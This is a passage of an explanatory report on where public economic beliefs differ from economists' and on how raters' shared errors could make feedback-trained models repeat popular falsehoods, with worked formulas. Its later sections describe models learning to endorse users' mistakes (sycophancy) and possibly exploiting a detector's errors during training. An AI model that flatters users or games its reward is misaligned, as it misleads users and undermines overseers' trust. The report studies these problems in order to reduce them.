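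Economists' survey answers reflect those exceptions. Most AEA respondents in 2020 rejected the claim that a large trade deficit harms the economy, but the majority was well short of 80%, so the claim is contested. Only the claim that a deficit of 100 means a country has lost 100 is wrong by definition and safe to correct. Democrats, with strong support from labor unions, have campaigned against trade deficits, and more recently so have Republicans under Trump.

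### Buying domestic goods and total employment

Buying a domestic product supports the job of whoever made it, and many people believe that if everyone bought domestic goods, there would be more jobs overall. In the wheat and cloth example, however, the home country gains work in cloth but loses work in wheat, because foreigners who sell less cloth can buy less wheat. Making a unit of cloth at home takes 2 hours from growing wheat, so the country gives up 2 units of wheat for cloth it could have imported for 1. It ends up with the same amount of cloth and one less unit of wheat.

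Everyone can see the reopened cloth mill, but few people see that farmer, who is in another industry and perhaps another state. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce of the Federal Reserve studied both the gains and the losses from the 2018 tariffs. Employment rose slightly at American factories that competed with imports. But other factories paid more for steel and parts, and foreign governments retaliated against American exports. On balance, the industries more exposed to the tariffs lost manufacturing jobs relative to others.

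Total employment over several years depends mostly on how many people want to work and on whether the central bank keeps spending close to what the economy can produce. If a switch to domestic goods adds demand when nearly everyone already has a job, the bank will tend to raise interest rates, and some other industry will shrink. When unemployment is high and interest rates are already near zero, the bank doesn't offset the new demand, so the switch can raise employment for a while, unless other countries respond in kind.

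Economists have voted mainly on whether "Buy American" rules raise *factory* employment, and too many were uncertain for the question to count as settled. The claim about all jobs is contested by the same standard, though an answer that ignores the industries these rules hurt would still mislead. Three quarters of the public accepted the "Buy American" claim, so the belief can't be confined to one party. According to the General Social Survey analysis, conservatives are somewhat more prone to anti-foreign bias in general.

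People who favor domestic goods are not always mistaken about employment. They may want to keep a local mill open, or the country to make its own medicines in case of war, while knowing that other jobs and some income will be lost. Gallup found in 2025 that 81% of Americans saw foreign trade mainly as an opportunity for growth, so many who like to buy American evidently don't think trade is harmful.

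## Common errors about jobs, growth and inflation

Many people who expect "Buy American" rules to raise total employment judge an economy more by how many people have jobs than by what those jobs produce. This is make-work bias, the failure to see saved labor as a gain. Caplan points out that nobody who receives a washing machine as a gift worries about how to fill the hours it saves. When a company learns to manage with fewer workers, the country also saves labor, but the workers it dismisses lose income, at least for a time, while other people benefit.

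The 1996 SAEE had several questions on make-work bias and on pessimistic bias, the tendency to think the economy is doing worse than it is.

| Answer | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| *Saving labor* | | |
| More technology in the workplace is good for the economy | 70% | 97% |
| Technology displacing workers is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 46% | 2% |
| Recent downsizing by large corporations is good for the economy | 21% | 54% |
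| Companies downsizing is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 59% | 5% |
| *Growth and living standards* | | |
| The average worker's wages fell behind the cost of living over 20 years | 71% | 42% |
| Most new jobs are low-paying | 79% | 32% |
| The average American's standard of living will rise over the next five years | 24% | 50% |
| The next generation will live better | 38% | 48% |

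*Share of each group giving the answer in 1996.*

Almost all the economists called new technology good for the economy, and none called it bad. Only just over half called downsizing good, while 16% called it bad and 27% thought it made little difference. Caplan treats hostility to downsizing as a typical make-work error, but a developer who followed him would be correcting raters for rejecting a claim that 46% of the economists did not endorse either. The economists' doubts were mostly about the short run. When interviewers asked about new technology, foreign competition and downsizing together, 93% of economists and 43% of the public expected the changes to be good for the country in 20 years.

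The questions on living standards are weaker evidence of public error. 42% of economists agreed with the public's gloomy answer that pay had fallen behind prices, 38% thought it had kept level, and 18% thought it had risen faster. The answer depends on the measure. Hourly earnings of ordinary production workers, adjusted by the consumer price index, fell between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, while total pay including health insurance and other benefits rose slowly. Fewer than half of the economists were optimistic about the next generation's prospects.

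### Why there is no fixed amount of work

Make-work bias often comes from the *lump-of-labor fallacy*, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. This belief leads people to think that machines leave less work for humans and that older workers should retire early to make room for the young.

The usual reply to the idea that the amount of work is fixed is the history of farming. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Caplan, 2007) reports figures from Michael Cox and Richard Alm showing that the United States needed nearly 95 of every 100 people to feed the country in 1800, 40 in 1900 and 3 by the end of the twentieth century. Economic historians put the share of workers in farming in 1800 lower, at around three quarters, but the argument is the same either way. If the amount of work were fixed, most Americans would now be idle. Instead, they do jobs that hardly existed in 1800, many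 of which nobody could have predicted.

A small example shows how the new jobs arise. Suppose 100 workers each earn 1 a day. Fifty grow food and fifty make everything else, and households spend 50 on each. A new machine, whose own cost is small enough to ignore, lets 25 workers grow the same amount of food. Farms compete, so the price of food falls until households pay 25 for it. Households can then spend the other 25 on other things, which is enough to pay the 25 workers who left the farms. All 100 people are working again, and the country has the same amount of food and 50% more of everything else. If the farms don't cut their prices, their owners keep the extra 25 and can spend it.

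The example depends on three assumptions. First, somebody has to spend the money that the machine saves. In a recession people may hold on to it, and employment then falls until spending recovers. Second, the farm workers must be able to do the new jobs, and a farmhand of 55 may not be. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that workers displaced by past automation had harder transitions and larger earnings losses than other people who lost their jobs. Third, the new work has to need people. The economist Wassily Leontief observed that the farm argument would have failed for horses, which tractors and trucks replaced without creating other work for them.

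Economists have long conceded the first two points. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, in a history of anxieties about technology, describe a debate that began in the late eighteenth century over how the short-run and long-run effects on workers would differ. ITIF, a think tank that favors rapid innovation, defends labor-saving technology in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) but accepts that the disruption is painful and that displaced workers need training. Whether new work will need people matters most for artificial intelligence, because a program that can take over an accountant's job may also be able to do the job the accountant would have moved to.

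### Whether AI will reduce employment

People have often predicted that new machines would cause mass unemployment. EPI, a labor-focused think tank, traces the worry from the Luddites, British textile workers of the early nineteenth century, to the personal computers of the 1980s. According to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education* (2026), a 1978 BBC documentary warned that microprocessors would eliminate millions of jobs. None of these technologies led to lasting mass unemployment. This is good evidence against the lump-of-labor fallacy, but weaker evidence about a technology that could do most kinds of work.

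In May 2026 the Center asked its American panel whether AI use would substantially raise unemployment rates in advanced countries over ten years. Weighted by confidence, 9% agreed, 25% disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain. About three quarters of those who took a side rejected the claim, but the uncertain share exceeds the working rule's limit of 25%, so the claim is contested. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley commented that past innovations had not had this effect but that "this time could be different". Most of the panel had rejected a simpler version of the claim in 2022, so economists seem to have become less willing to rule it out, though the change in wording may explain part of the difference.

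Some panelists thought unemployment was the wrong measure. In the Clark Center's record of the vote, Erik Hurst of Chicago commented that technologies that displace labor have historically reduced participation rather than raised unemployment. The *participation rate* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the *unemployment rate* is the share of that group without a job. If 600 of 1,000 adults work and 26 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 26/626, or 4.2%. If 50 people lose their jobs and keep looking, it rises to 12.1%. If those 50 give up looking, it rises only to 4.5%, but participation falls from 62.6% to 57.6%. The claim "AI will not raise unemployment much" can therefore be true even when AI has put many people out of work.

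#### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about participation directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies and policy institutes, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, given everything they expected to happen. They then made the same forecasts for three scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid, and gave the probability of each. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person could.

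The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. Their median forecast was that, with rapid progress, participation would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the long-run decline to AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, estimates at about 10 million jobs. They forecast unemployment of only 6% in that scenario, consistent with Hurst's comment. Without assuming any scenario, they expected participation of about 58% in 2050. The study describes the expected decline as consistent with an aging population, but the Congressional Budget Office, which also allows for aging, projects about 62%.

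Economists were also very unsure. Their 80% range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts came from differences between the scenarios. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how capable it would become.

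On AI and jobs, the differences between the study's five groups (it counts AI industry and policy people separately) were small compared with the differences within them. A typical economist and a typical member of the public may be closer to each other than two economists are. That leaves developers little gap to correct, unlike the earlier claims about rent caps or tariffs, where the public is confused and economists are fairly united. Economists and the public do differ on policy. For example, 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, but that is largely a normative question.

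#### What has happened so far

Evidence from the labor market is mixed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs considers AI layoffs delayed and expects another year of little hiring and few layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment, which would hurt first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs.

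Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers after chatbots became common, according to a review by Karger and colleagues. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that was not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something other than AI adoption may have caused at least part of the decline. In October 2026, a Yale Budget Lab analysis found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

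Large numbers in the news about AI and jobs can mislead. Goldman Sachs projects that AI could displace about 9% of American workers over a decade. The forecast counts people who leave their current jobs, many of whom will find others. Spread evenly, it comes to about 1.5 million people a year, while American employers lay off or discharge around 20 million in an ordinary year. Employers blamed AI for about 21% of the job cuts they announced between January and September 2026, but they choose which reason to give, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak.

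#### When the "make-work" label is itself an error

Suppose a user asks whether AI will leave many people without work. One answer is that many jobs will probably disappear and economists don't know whether enough new ones will replace them. Another is that the fear is an old fallacy, because technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed. A developer who based the answer key on the 1996 survey would conclude that a rater who chose the first answer had make-work bias. Judging by the 2026 vote, the first answer is more accurate, and training a model against it would make the model overconfident.

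A third answer might predict mass unemployment because there is only so much work to go round. That reasoning is wrong even if the prediction turns out to be right. A developer can safely correct the claims that every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people, and that a country gets poorer by producing the same goods with less labor. Whether AI will cause lasting unemployment is contested, and so is the claim that it will reduce the earning power of many high-skilled workers. In 2026, 51% of the panel accepted that second claim, 13% rejected it and 36% were uncertain.

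Raters may well find hopeful and gloomy answers about AI's effect on jobs equally plausible. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which 65% of people worldwide expected AI to eliminate jobs and 43% expected it to create them. Most economists expect AI to eliminate some jobs and create others.

### How people misjudge current conditions

Many people greatly overestimate unemployment, even though the rate is easy to look up. In the 1996 SAEE, the public's average guess at the share of Americans who were unemployed but looking for work was 20.6%, and 40% of respondents said 20% or more. The true figure was a little over 5%, and 11% of respondents gave an answer between 5 and 6%. *The Murky World of Economic Journalism* (Heyboer 1996) mentions a 71-year-old widow who thought half the country was out of work. The public also overestimated inflation, with an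 average guess of 13.5% when the actual rate was about 3%.

People were slightly better at judging whether conditions had improved. Unemployment had fallen over the previous five years, and 37% knew this, but 33% thought it had risen. Inflation had also fallen, but only 16% knew.

Personal experience probably explains some of this. In the SAEE, 33% of the public but only 16% of economists had been laid off in the past five years or had an immediate family member who was. Among the public, 44% said their family's income was falling behind the cost of living, compared with 8% of economists. Someone who knows several people out of work has real evidence about a town or an industry, and is wrong only to assume that the whole country is the same.

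The pattern was similar in 2024. In a Harris Poll that May, 49% of Americans believed unemployment was at a 50-year high, when it had been below 4% for more than two years (*Nearly everything Americans believe about the economy is wrong*, newspaper column, 2024). The same share thought the stock market was down for the year, when it was up more than 10%. In the same poll, 55% thought the economy was only getting worse (Talbot Spy, *Highlights of a comprehensive Harris Poll*, 2024). The vast majority of Republicans and fewer than 40% of Democrats believed the economy was shrinking and getting worse. A Democrat was president at the time, and Republicans and Democrats usually swap places in consumer confidence surveys when the White House changes parties.

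Some of the answers may reflect differences in vocabulary. Economists use "recession" for a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months, while many people use it for any time when money is tight. A rater who marks down the sentence "the country is not in a recession" may be objecting to the suggestion that families are doing fine.

#### Claims that expire

Claims about the present economy have to be checked against a date, whereas the claim that a tariff is a tax on imports will still be true in ten years. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) gives the figures needed to test one claim about current conditions, that American employers have almost stopped adding jobs.

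| Period | Average jobs added per month | "Employers have almost stopped adding jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 491,000 | False |
| 2023–2024 | 166,000 | False |
| 2025 | 9,700 | Nearly true |
| 2026, to October | 86,000 | False |

*American job growth by period.*

A pessimistic claim about jobs that was wrong in 2024 could be nearly right a year later. In 2025, healthcare employers added more than 387,000 jobs while all other employers together cut more than 270,000, so the claim was true of most of the economy. By October 2026, factories had added 101,000 jobs after cutting 113,000 the year before, helped by the construction of data centers for AI. Unemployment rose from 4.0% in January 2025 to about 4.5% that November, then was back to 4.1% in October 2026. The claim that unemployment is rising therefore went from true to false within about a year. The claim that it is at a 50-year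 high was false throughout, since the rate had passed 14% in 2020.

The break-even point, the number of new jobs a country needs each month to keep unemployment steady, changes with the growth of its workforce. Some economists think the United States now needs almost none because fewer immigrants are arriving and more people are retiring. By that estimate, 86,000 new jobs a month, which would have been weak in 2023, is decent in 2026.

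Output grew by about 2.4% in 2025, the starting point in Karger and colleagues' study, so calling that year a recession was wrong by the usual definition. But people who used the word may have meant that it had become very hard to find a job, which fit the data well. Claims about living standards can also be right for a particular year. Economists expected hourly pay in November 2026 to be 3% higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in nearly six years. If prices rose by more than 3% over those months, the average worker could buy less, and "wages are falling behind" would be correct for that year, whatever had happened over the previous twenty.

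These dates matter in training because raters judge an answer in one month, the developer trains on their choices some months later, and users may still be asking the model questions a year after that. A comparison collected in late 2025 that rewarded "hiring has almost stopped" would have been fair at the time but would teach a falsehood by mid-2026. Correcting for pessimism can cause the same problem. An answer key written in 2024 that marked every worry about hiring as pessimistic bias would have been wrong for most of 2025. An answer that gives a figure with its month, and says it may have changed, is less likely to become false than one that describes the economy as strong or weak.

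### Why many households expect higher interest rates to raise inflation

When inflation is high, central banks usually raise interest rates. Borrowing becomes more expensive, so people buy fewer houses and cars, and firms buy fewer machines. With weaker sales, firms find it harder to raise prices and have less need to compete for workers by raising pay. Inflation slows, usually after a year or more. Many people believe that higher interest rates raise inflation.

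Peter Andre, Carlo Pizzinelli, Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart measured this belief in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (2022), using about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts. They gave everyone the same recent figures for inflation and unemployment, to remove disagreement about the current state of the economy, which many people misjudge. They then asked each person to forecast both rates in a baseline case and again after an unexpected shock. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect the person expects the shock to have. The shocks were a jump in the price of oil, a rise in income taxes, an increase in government spending and a rise of half a percentage point in the Federal Reserve's main interest rate.

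On average, the experts expected the higher interest rate to reduce inflation, while the households expected it to increase inflation. Households also expected higher income taxes to increase inflation, though in standard theory these too reduce spending and therefore prices. The two groups agreed more closely about oil. Individual answers varied widely, even among experts, and often differed on the direction of an effect as well as its size.

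When the researchers asked respondents what they had been thinking about, experts mostly mentioned weaker demand, while households more often said that firms pay more to borrow and pass the cost on to customers. Which explanation came to mind depended partly on people's own experience and on what the survey had just prompted them to consider. If raters behave similarly, their choice between two answers on interest rates may depend on which mechanism each answer describes. An answer that explains the effect on demand may persuade raters who would have predicted the opposite in a poll. Nobody appears to have tested this with raters.

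#### What households get right

The households' reasoning has some basis, because firms borrow to pay for stock and wages. Economists call the effect of interest rates on firms' expenses the *cost channel*. Suppose a shop has $40 of short-term debt for every $100 of yearly sales. A rise of half a percentage point in interest rates adds $0.20 to its yearly costs, so its prices would go up by 0.2% if it passed on all of the increase. This would raise prices once rather than cause continuing inflation, and weaker demand pushes prices down for much longer. But in the first few months, customers may see only the effect of the higher costs.

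Higher interest rates also raise the cost of living in ways that official inflation figures leave out. The monthly payment on a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 is about $1,265 at 3% and about $1,996 at 7%. American mortgage rates rose by about that much between 2021 and 2023, but the consumer price index has not counted mortgage interest since 1983. Instead, it estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their homes. *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living* (Bolhuis, Cramer, Schulz and Summers, 2024) argues that borrowing costs explain much of why Americans remained so gloomy after inflation had come down. A household that needed a new mortgage in 2023 was right that higher rates had raised its cost of living, but would be wrong to conclude that they had raised inflation.

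People also see interest rates and inflation rise together, because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and inflation kept climbing to 9.1% that June. By June 2023 it had fallen to about 3%. Early statistical studies also often found prices rising for a while after a rate increase. Economists call this the *price puzzle*, and many attribute most of it to central banks acting on information about future inflation that the studies left out.

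Turkey's government acted on the popular view that high interest rates cause inflation, which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan shared. In late 2021 the central bank cut its rate from 19% to 14% while prices were already rising fast. The lira collapsed, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Higher world energy prices caused part of the increase, but nothing in the episode supports the idea that lower rates bring inflation down.

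None of the panel votes described so far covers whether higher interest rates raise or lower inflation, so the classification is again based on research. A developer can treat "raising interest rates increases inflation over the next few years" as an error. But higher rates do raise some firms' costs and many borrowers' bills, and an answer that omits this will sound wrong to people with new mortgages.

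### What people think causes inflation

Stefanie Stantcheva of Harvard, Alberto Binetti and Francesco Nuzzi ran a detailed online survey of Americans' wider beliefs about inflation, published as *People's Understanding of Inflation* (2024). The survey included an experiment that gave some respondents information about inflation and another that asked people to choose between hypothetical policies.

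People most often blamed inflation on government actions, including foreign aid and spending on wars, and on rising production costs from the pandemic, oil prices and broken supply chains. The production-cost explanation is close to what many economists would say about 2021 and 2022. But Caplan puts foreign aid at around 1% of federal spending, and federal spending is about a quarter of the economy, so aid is roughly 0.25% of GDP. Because aid is so small and much of it goes abroad or pays for goods used there, even doubling it could hardly move American prices. A developer can correct the claim about foreign aid with simple arithmetic.

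The respondents also believed that a government can reduce inflation without reducing economic activity or raising unemployment, and the information experiment did little to change their minds. This belief fits their opposition to higher interest rates, which would do needless harm if inflation could be reduced painlessly. Economics textbooks teach the opposite, at least for the short run. In June 2022 Lawrence Summers estimated that controlling inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5%. Over the following year inflation fell by about six percentage points while unemployment stayed below 4%, which many economists attribute mainly to recovering supply chains and falling energy prices. The public's view was closer to the truth than Summers's forecast for 2022–2023, but it was too general, because central banks have caused deep recessions while reducing inflation, as the Federal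 Reserve did in the early 1980s. Training a model to say that reducing inflation always raises unemployment is therefore no safer than training it to say that it never does.

*Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (Stantcheva, 2024) used two further surveys of representative samples and found that people dislike inflation mainly because they think it reduces what their pay can buy. Many thought employers could raise wages to match prices but hold them down to increase profits, much as others blame greed for rising prices. Few associated inflation with anything good, such as lower unemployment. When strong demand pushes up prices, it usually also pushes up employment and pay, but workers who get raises at such times tend to credit their own effort and blame the economy for the higher prices.

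Raters may also misjudge a correct answer because they take "inflation" to mean high prices rather than the rate at which prices rise. If inflation falls from 9% one year to 3% the next, prices are still rising, and something that cost $100 at the start of the two years costs about $112 at the end. A rater who has just paid $112 may read "inflation has fallen sharply" as a claim that prices have gone down, and mark it as false. Adding "but prices are still higher than they were" avoids the misunderstanding and makes the answer more complete.

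## Calculating which errors feedback would reward

Even if most of the public believes a mistaken claim, answers that repeat it may not win most preference comparisons. Raters differ from the public, and a rater who holds the mistaken belief may still choose the correct answer after reading it. To predict how strongly feedback would push a model toward the mistake, a developer has to estimate how many raters believe the claim and how often those raters would prefer answers that repeat it.

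### From public belief to rater belief

Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, used the 1996 SAEE to find which members of the public answer more like economists. On the 31 questions where being an economist made a significant difference, people with more schooling were closer to economists on 19 and further away on two. Men were closer than women on 15 and further away on two. People with secure jobs were closer on 16, people whose incomes had recently grown on 14, and people who expected their incomes to grow on 12, and none of these three groups was further away on any question.

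Income made a difference on four questions, and on three of them richer people were further from economists. Conservatives were closer to economists than liberals were on nine questions and further away on seven. A developer who hires well-paid professionals as raters should therefore expect any improvement to come from their schooling and job security, not from their pay or politics.

Schooling matters much more for some beliefs than for others. Caplan estimated how an otherwise average person would answer after postgraduate study.

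| Belief | Average person | Same person with postgraduate study | Same person as an economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| High taxes are a major reason the economy is not doing better | 61.9% | 44.3% | 40.3% |
| Supply and demand, more than oil companies' pursuit of profit, explains higher gasoline prices | 22.6% | 30.6% | 80.8% |

*Caplan's estimates from the 1996 survey.*

Postgraduate study closes about four fifths of the gap on taxes but about a seventh of the gap on gasoline prices. A pool of highly educated raters would still mostly blame the oil companies. Caplan's model gives every step of schooling the same weight, so a college graduate falls in between, at about 52% on taxes and 27% on gasoline. Those figures are roughly 10 points closer to economists on taxes and 5 points closer on gasoline.

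Part of this effect may come from ability rather than schooling. *Intelligence makes people think like economists*, a later study of the General Social Survey, found that the estimated effect of education fell sharply after controlling for intelligence. Sending raters on a course may therefore improve their judgments less than the uncontrolled estimate suggests. That estimate is still useful for predicting what graduates believe, because a developer who recruits graduates also gets their ability.

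#### What is known about raters

Developers publish little about who their raters are. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The documents mostly covered how raters compared answers, with little on how companies chose and trained the raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

The best available description of the raters is several years old. According to Chalkidis, the raters for Anthropic's 2022 work lived in the United States, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how it chose them. The company selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for accuracy, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with others. It hoped that a large,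 varied group would do as well as a smaller group that it checked more closely.

As with majority voting, though, adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stress, which might push many raters in the same direction at once. They have no data on this hypothesis yet, but the arithmetic also applies to a shared belief about oil companies. They also note that preference datasets do not reliably identify which rater made each choice. Without that information, a developer can't check whether the raters who preferred a popular error also believed it.

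Newer studies sometimes describe their raters in more detail. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people which of two actions was preferable in a series of scenarios, and found similar preferences across nationalities, ages and genders. But the researchers were evaluating models rather than training them, and they did not break down preferences by schooling or job security. Agreement about good behavior is also weak evidence of agreement about tariffs.

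This evidence suggests that a pool of raters like Anthropic's in 2022 would probably be 5 to 10 points less likely than the public to hold a typical economic error. Insecure work could cancel part of that advantage. In Caplan's estimates, an otherwise average person with the least job security accepts supply and demand as the explanation for gasoline prices only 17.9% of the time, so insecurity moves people about as far from economists as a college degree moves them closer. For American raters, the share of the public that holds an error is therefore a reasonable high estimate, and 10 points less is a reasonable low one. Neither survey covers raters in other countries, who may believe quite different things.

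#### Raters with no settled opinion

Some raters have no belief to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person rated nearly identical material twice. In one dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of the pairs. In another, which used looser matches, they differed by that much in about 36%. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

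The researchers then examined 44 pairs in which identical material received scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these (57%) to raters having no real preference. The 57% applies only to cases already known to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen out such raters in advance and the calculation has to allow for them.

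### The formula

Suppose a share *p* of raters hold a false belief, and they have to choose between an answer that states it and an answer that corrects it. Believers choose the false answer with probability *a*, and everyone else chooses it with probability *b*. The share of comparisons that reward the error is

w = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The reward model turns this share into a difference between the two answers' scores. In its usual form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that raters will prefer one answer over another equal the difference between their scores. With enough comparisons, the reward gap is therefore

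gap = ln [ w / (1 − w) ]

A positive gap means the false answer scores higher. In the idealized version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each answer by e raised to the power of *s* times its score, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The strength *s* is high when developers put a lot of weight on the score and little on staying close to the starting model. For two answers the rescaling cancels, which leaves

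odds of the false answer after training = odds before × e^(s × gap)

To use the formula, we assume that *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.1 and *s* = 5, and that the base model gives the false answer 10% of the time. Nobody has measured these values for economic questions. We set *a* below 1 because we expect a clear correction to persuade some believers, and *b* above 0 because a few people who know better may still choose the false answer, either carelessly or because they prefer its tone.

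About 76% of the public in Sapienza and Zingales's survey agreed that "Buy American" rules raise factory employment. With the unrounded 75.65%,

w = 0.7565 × 0.7 + 0.2435 × 0.1 = 0.554

About 55% of comparisons reward the popular answer, so the reward gap is ln(0.554/0.446), or about 0.22. Training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(5 × 0.22), or about 3, which raises them from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 3. The model then gives the popular answer about 25% of the time. This example only illustrates the method, because the claim is contested: about a third of the economists took no side on it.

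Feedback would instead make models less likely to claim that car standards cut emissions more cheaply than a carbon tax. About 64% of the public rejected the economists' view that the tax is cheaper, but nearly a third of raters who share the public's view choose the better answer when they see it. The wrong answer therefore wins 48% of comparisons under the formula, which gives a gap of about −0.07 and lowers the error rate from 10% to about 7%.

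The break-even point is the belief share at which exactly half of the comparisons reward the error:

p = (0.5 − b) / (a − b) = 0.4 / 0.6 = two thirds

#### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on *a*, the chance that a believer rewards the false answer. The table varies only *a* in the "Buy American" example.

| Chance that a believer chooses the false answer | Belief share needed to break even | Comparisons that reward the false answer | Errors after training |
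|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 40% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 48% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 55% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 63% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 71% | 90% |

If a good correction persuades half of the believers, feedback never makes the error more common, however many raters believe it at the start. If the correction persuades only one in ten, the error comes to dominate. The formula is therefore much better at ranking claims than at predicting error rates. As long as *a* and *b* are similar from claim to claim, the ranking depends mostly on *p*, which surveys have measured. A developer could replace the guesses with measurements by asking a few hundred raters what they believe and comparing their beliefs with their choices.

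Training strength changes the size of the push but not its direction. With the "Buy American" gap, errors rise from 10% to 12% at a strength of 1, 25% at 5 and 49% at 10. Feedback adds the most errors when the base model is already unsure. Training at strength 5 would raise the share of popular answers from 50% to 75%, but from 1% to only 3%.

When a claim is within a few points of break-even, the choices of raters with no opinion can determine whether feedback increases or reduces errors. The calculation for car standards assumed that the 14% of the public who were unsure would choose the false answer only 10% of the time, as well-informed raters would. If they choose at random, the false answer wins 54% of comparisons rather than 48%, and errors rise to 19% instead of falling to 7%.

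### When a score gap changes a model

The formula assumes that every false answer gets one score and every correct answer another. Real answers vary, and Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when they do. Let *g* be 1 if an answer contains the error and 0 if it does not, and let *r* be its score. They proved that

change in error rate = Cov(g, e^(s × r)) / E[e^(s × r)]

with both the covariance and the average taken over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive when answers that contain the error tend to carry larger weights than the rest, and the error becomes more common exactly when this is so. In the "Buy American" example, the right-hand side is about 0.147, which is the same rise from 10% to about 25%.

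When training is light, this simplifies to the *mean-gap condition*, under which errors increase if false answers score higher on average than correct ones. The mean gap is the average log-odds that a false answer beats a correct one, over all such pairs. It can be negative even when false answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of a model's false answers are fluent and beat correct answers 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude and win only 1% of the time. False answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the crude ones' very low odds pull the mean gap down to about −0.09, so very light training would make errors slightly rarer.

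Stronger training reverses this. At a strength of 5, it multiplies the weight of the fluent false answers by about 7.6 and almost eliminates the crude ones, raising errors from 10% to 43%. The error rate under strong training depends on how good the *best* false answers look to raters. This is worrying for economics because popular errors often come with a simple and satisfying story.

Strong training can also favor rare, very good corrections. Suppose false answers score 0.22 above an ordinary correction, as in the "Buy American" example, but one correction in ten is so clear that it scores a full point above the others, and raters would prefer it to the false answer about 69% of the time. False answers still score higher on average, so light training makes errors more common. But at a strength of 5, the model mostly gives the excellent corrections, and errors fall to about 2%. A few very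 good explanations of rent caps could therefore reduce errors more than many mediocre ones, provided the model can already produce them occasionally.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the result depends on how the answers rank, not on the gaps between their scores. If all false answers scored slightly above all correct ones, keeping the highest-scoring of five answers would raise errors from 10% to 41%, and keeping the highest-scoring of 20 would raise them to 88%. If the false answers scored slightly below the correct ones, errors would nearly disappear. For claims near break-even, the outcome therefore depends on tiny differences in raters' choices.

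#### Where the bias comes from

In the formula, a preference for replies that support the user raises both *a* and *b*, while self-agreement is the difference between them. If *a* and *b* were equal, raters' beliefs would have no effect on feedback.

Shapira and colleagues' experiments on general-knowledge questions support the link between scores and behavior. Replies that endorsed the user's mistake outscored corrections slightly more often when the user challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?". The score gap between endorsements and corrections also predicted whether keeping only the highest-scoring replies made errors more or less common, even though the researchers had measured the gap on another model's replies. A model also endorsed users' mistakes more often after the full training procedure than before it. The researchers did not record what any rater believed, so the experiments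 do not test the first half of the calculation, from beliefs to scores.

#### A penalty that cancels the push

They also derived a correction. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every reply that agrees with the user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops errors from increasing is

λ = max { 0, (1/s) × ln (M₁ / M₀) }

M₁ is the average of e^(s × r) over the replies that agree with the claim, and M₀ is the same average over the replies that correct it. When each kind of reply has a single score, the penalty needed is the reward gap, or zero if the gap is negative. A penalty of 0.22 would cancel the push toward agreement in the "Buy American" example, and the claim about car standards would need no penalty.

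The penalty only restores the base model's error rate, so if the base model gave the false answer 10% of the time, the trained one would too. It also requires software that can recognise the replies to penalise. In Shapira and colleagues' setting, the software has to detect agreement with the user, which is hard when the user only hints at a belief, and the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. When the user asks a neutral question, as in the rent case, there is no stated view to detect, so the software would have to recognise the false claim itself. The developer would first need a list of settled errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy.

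### Which claims feedback would probably reward

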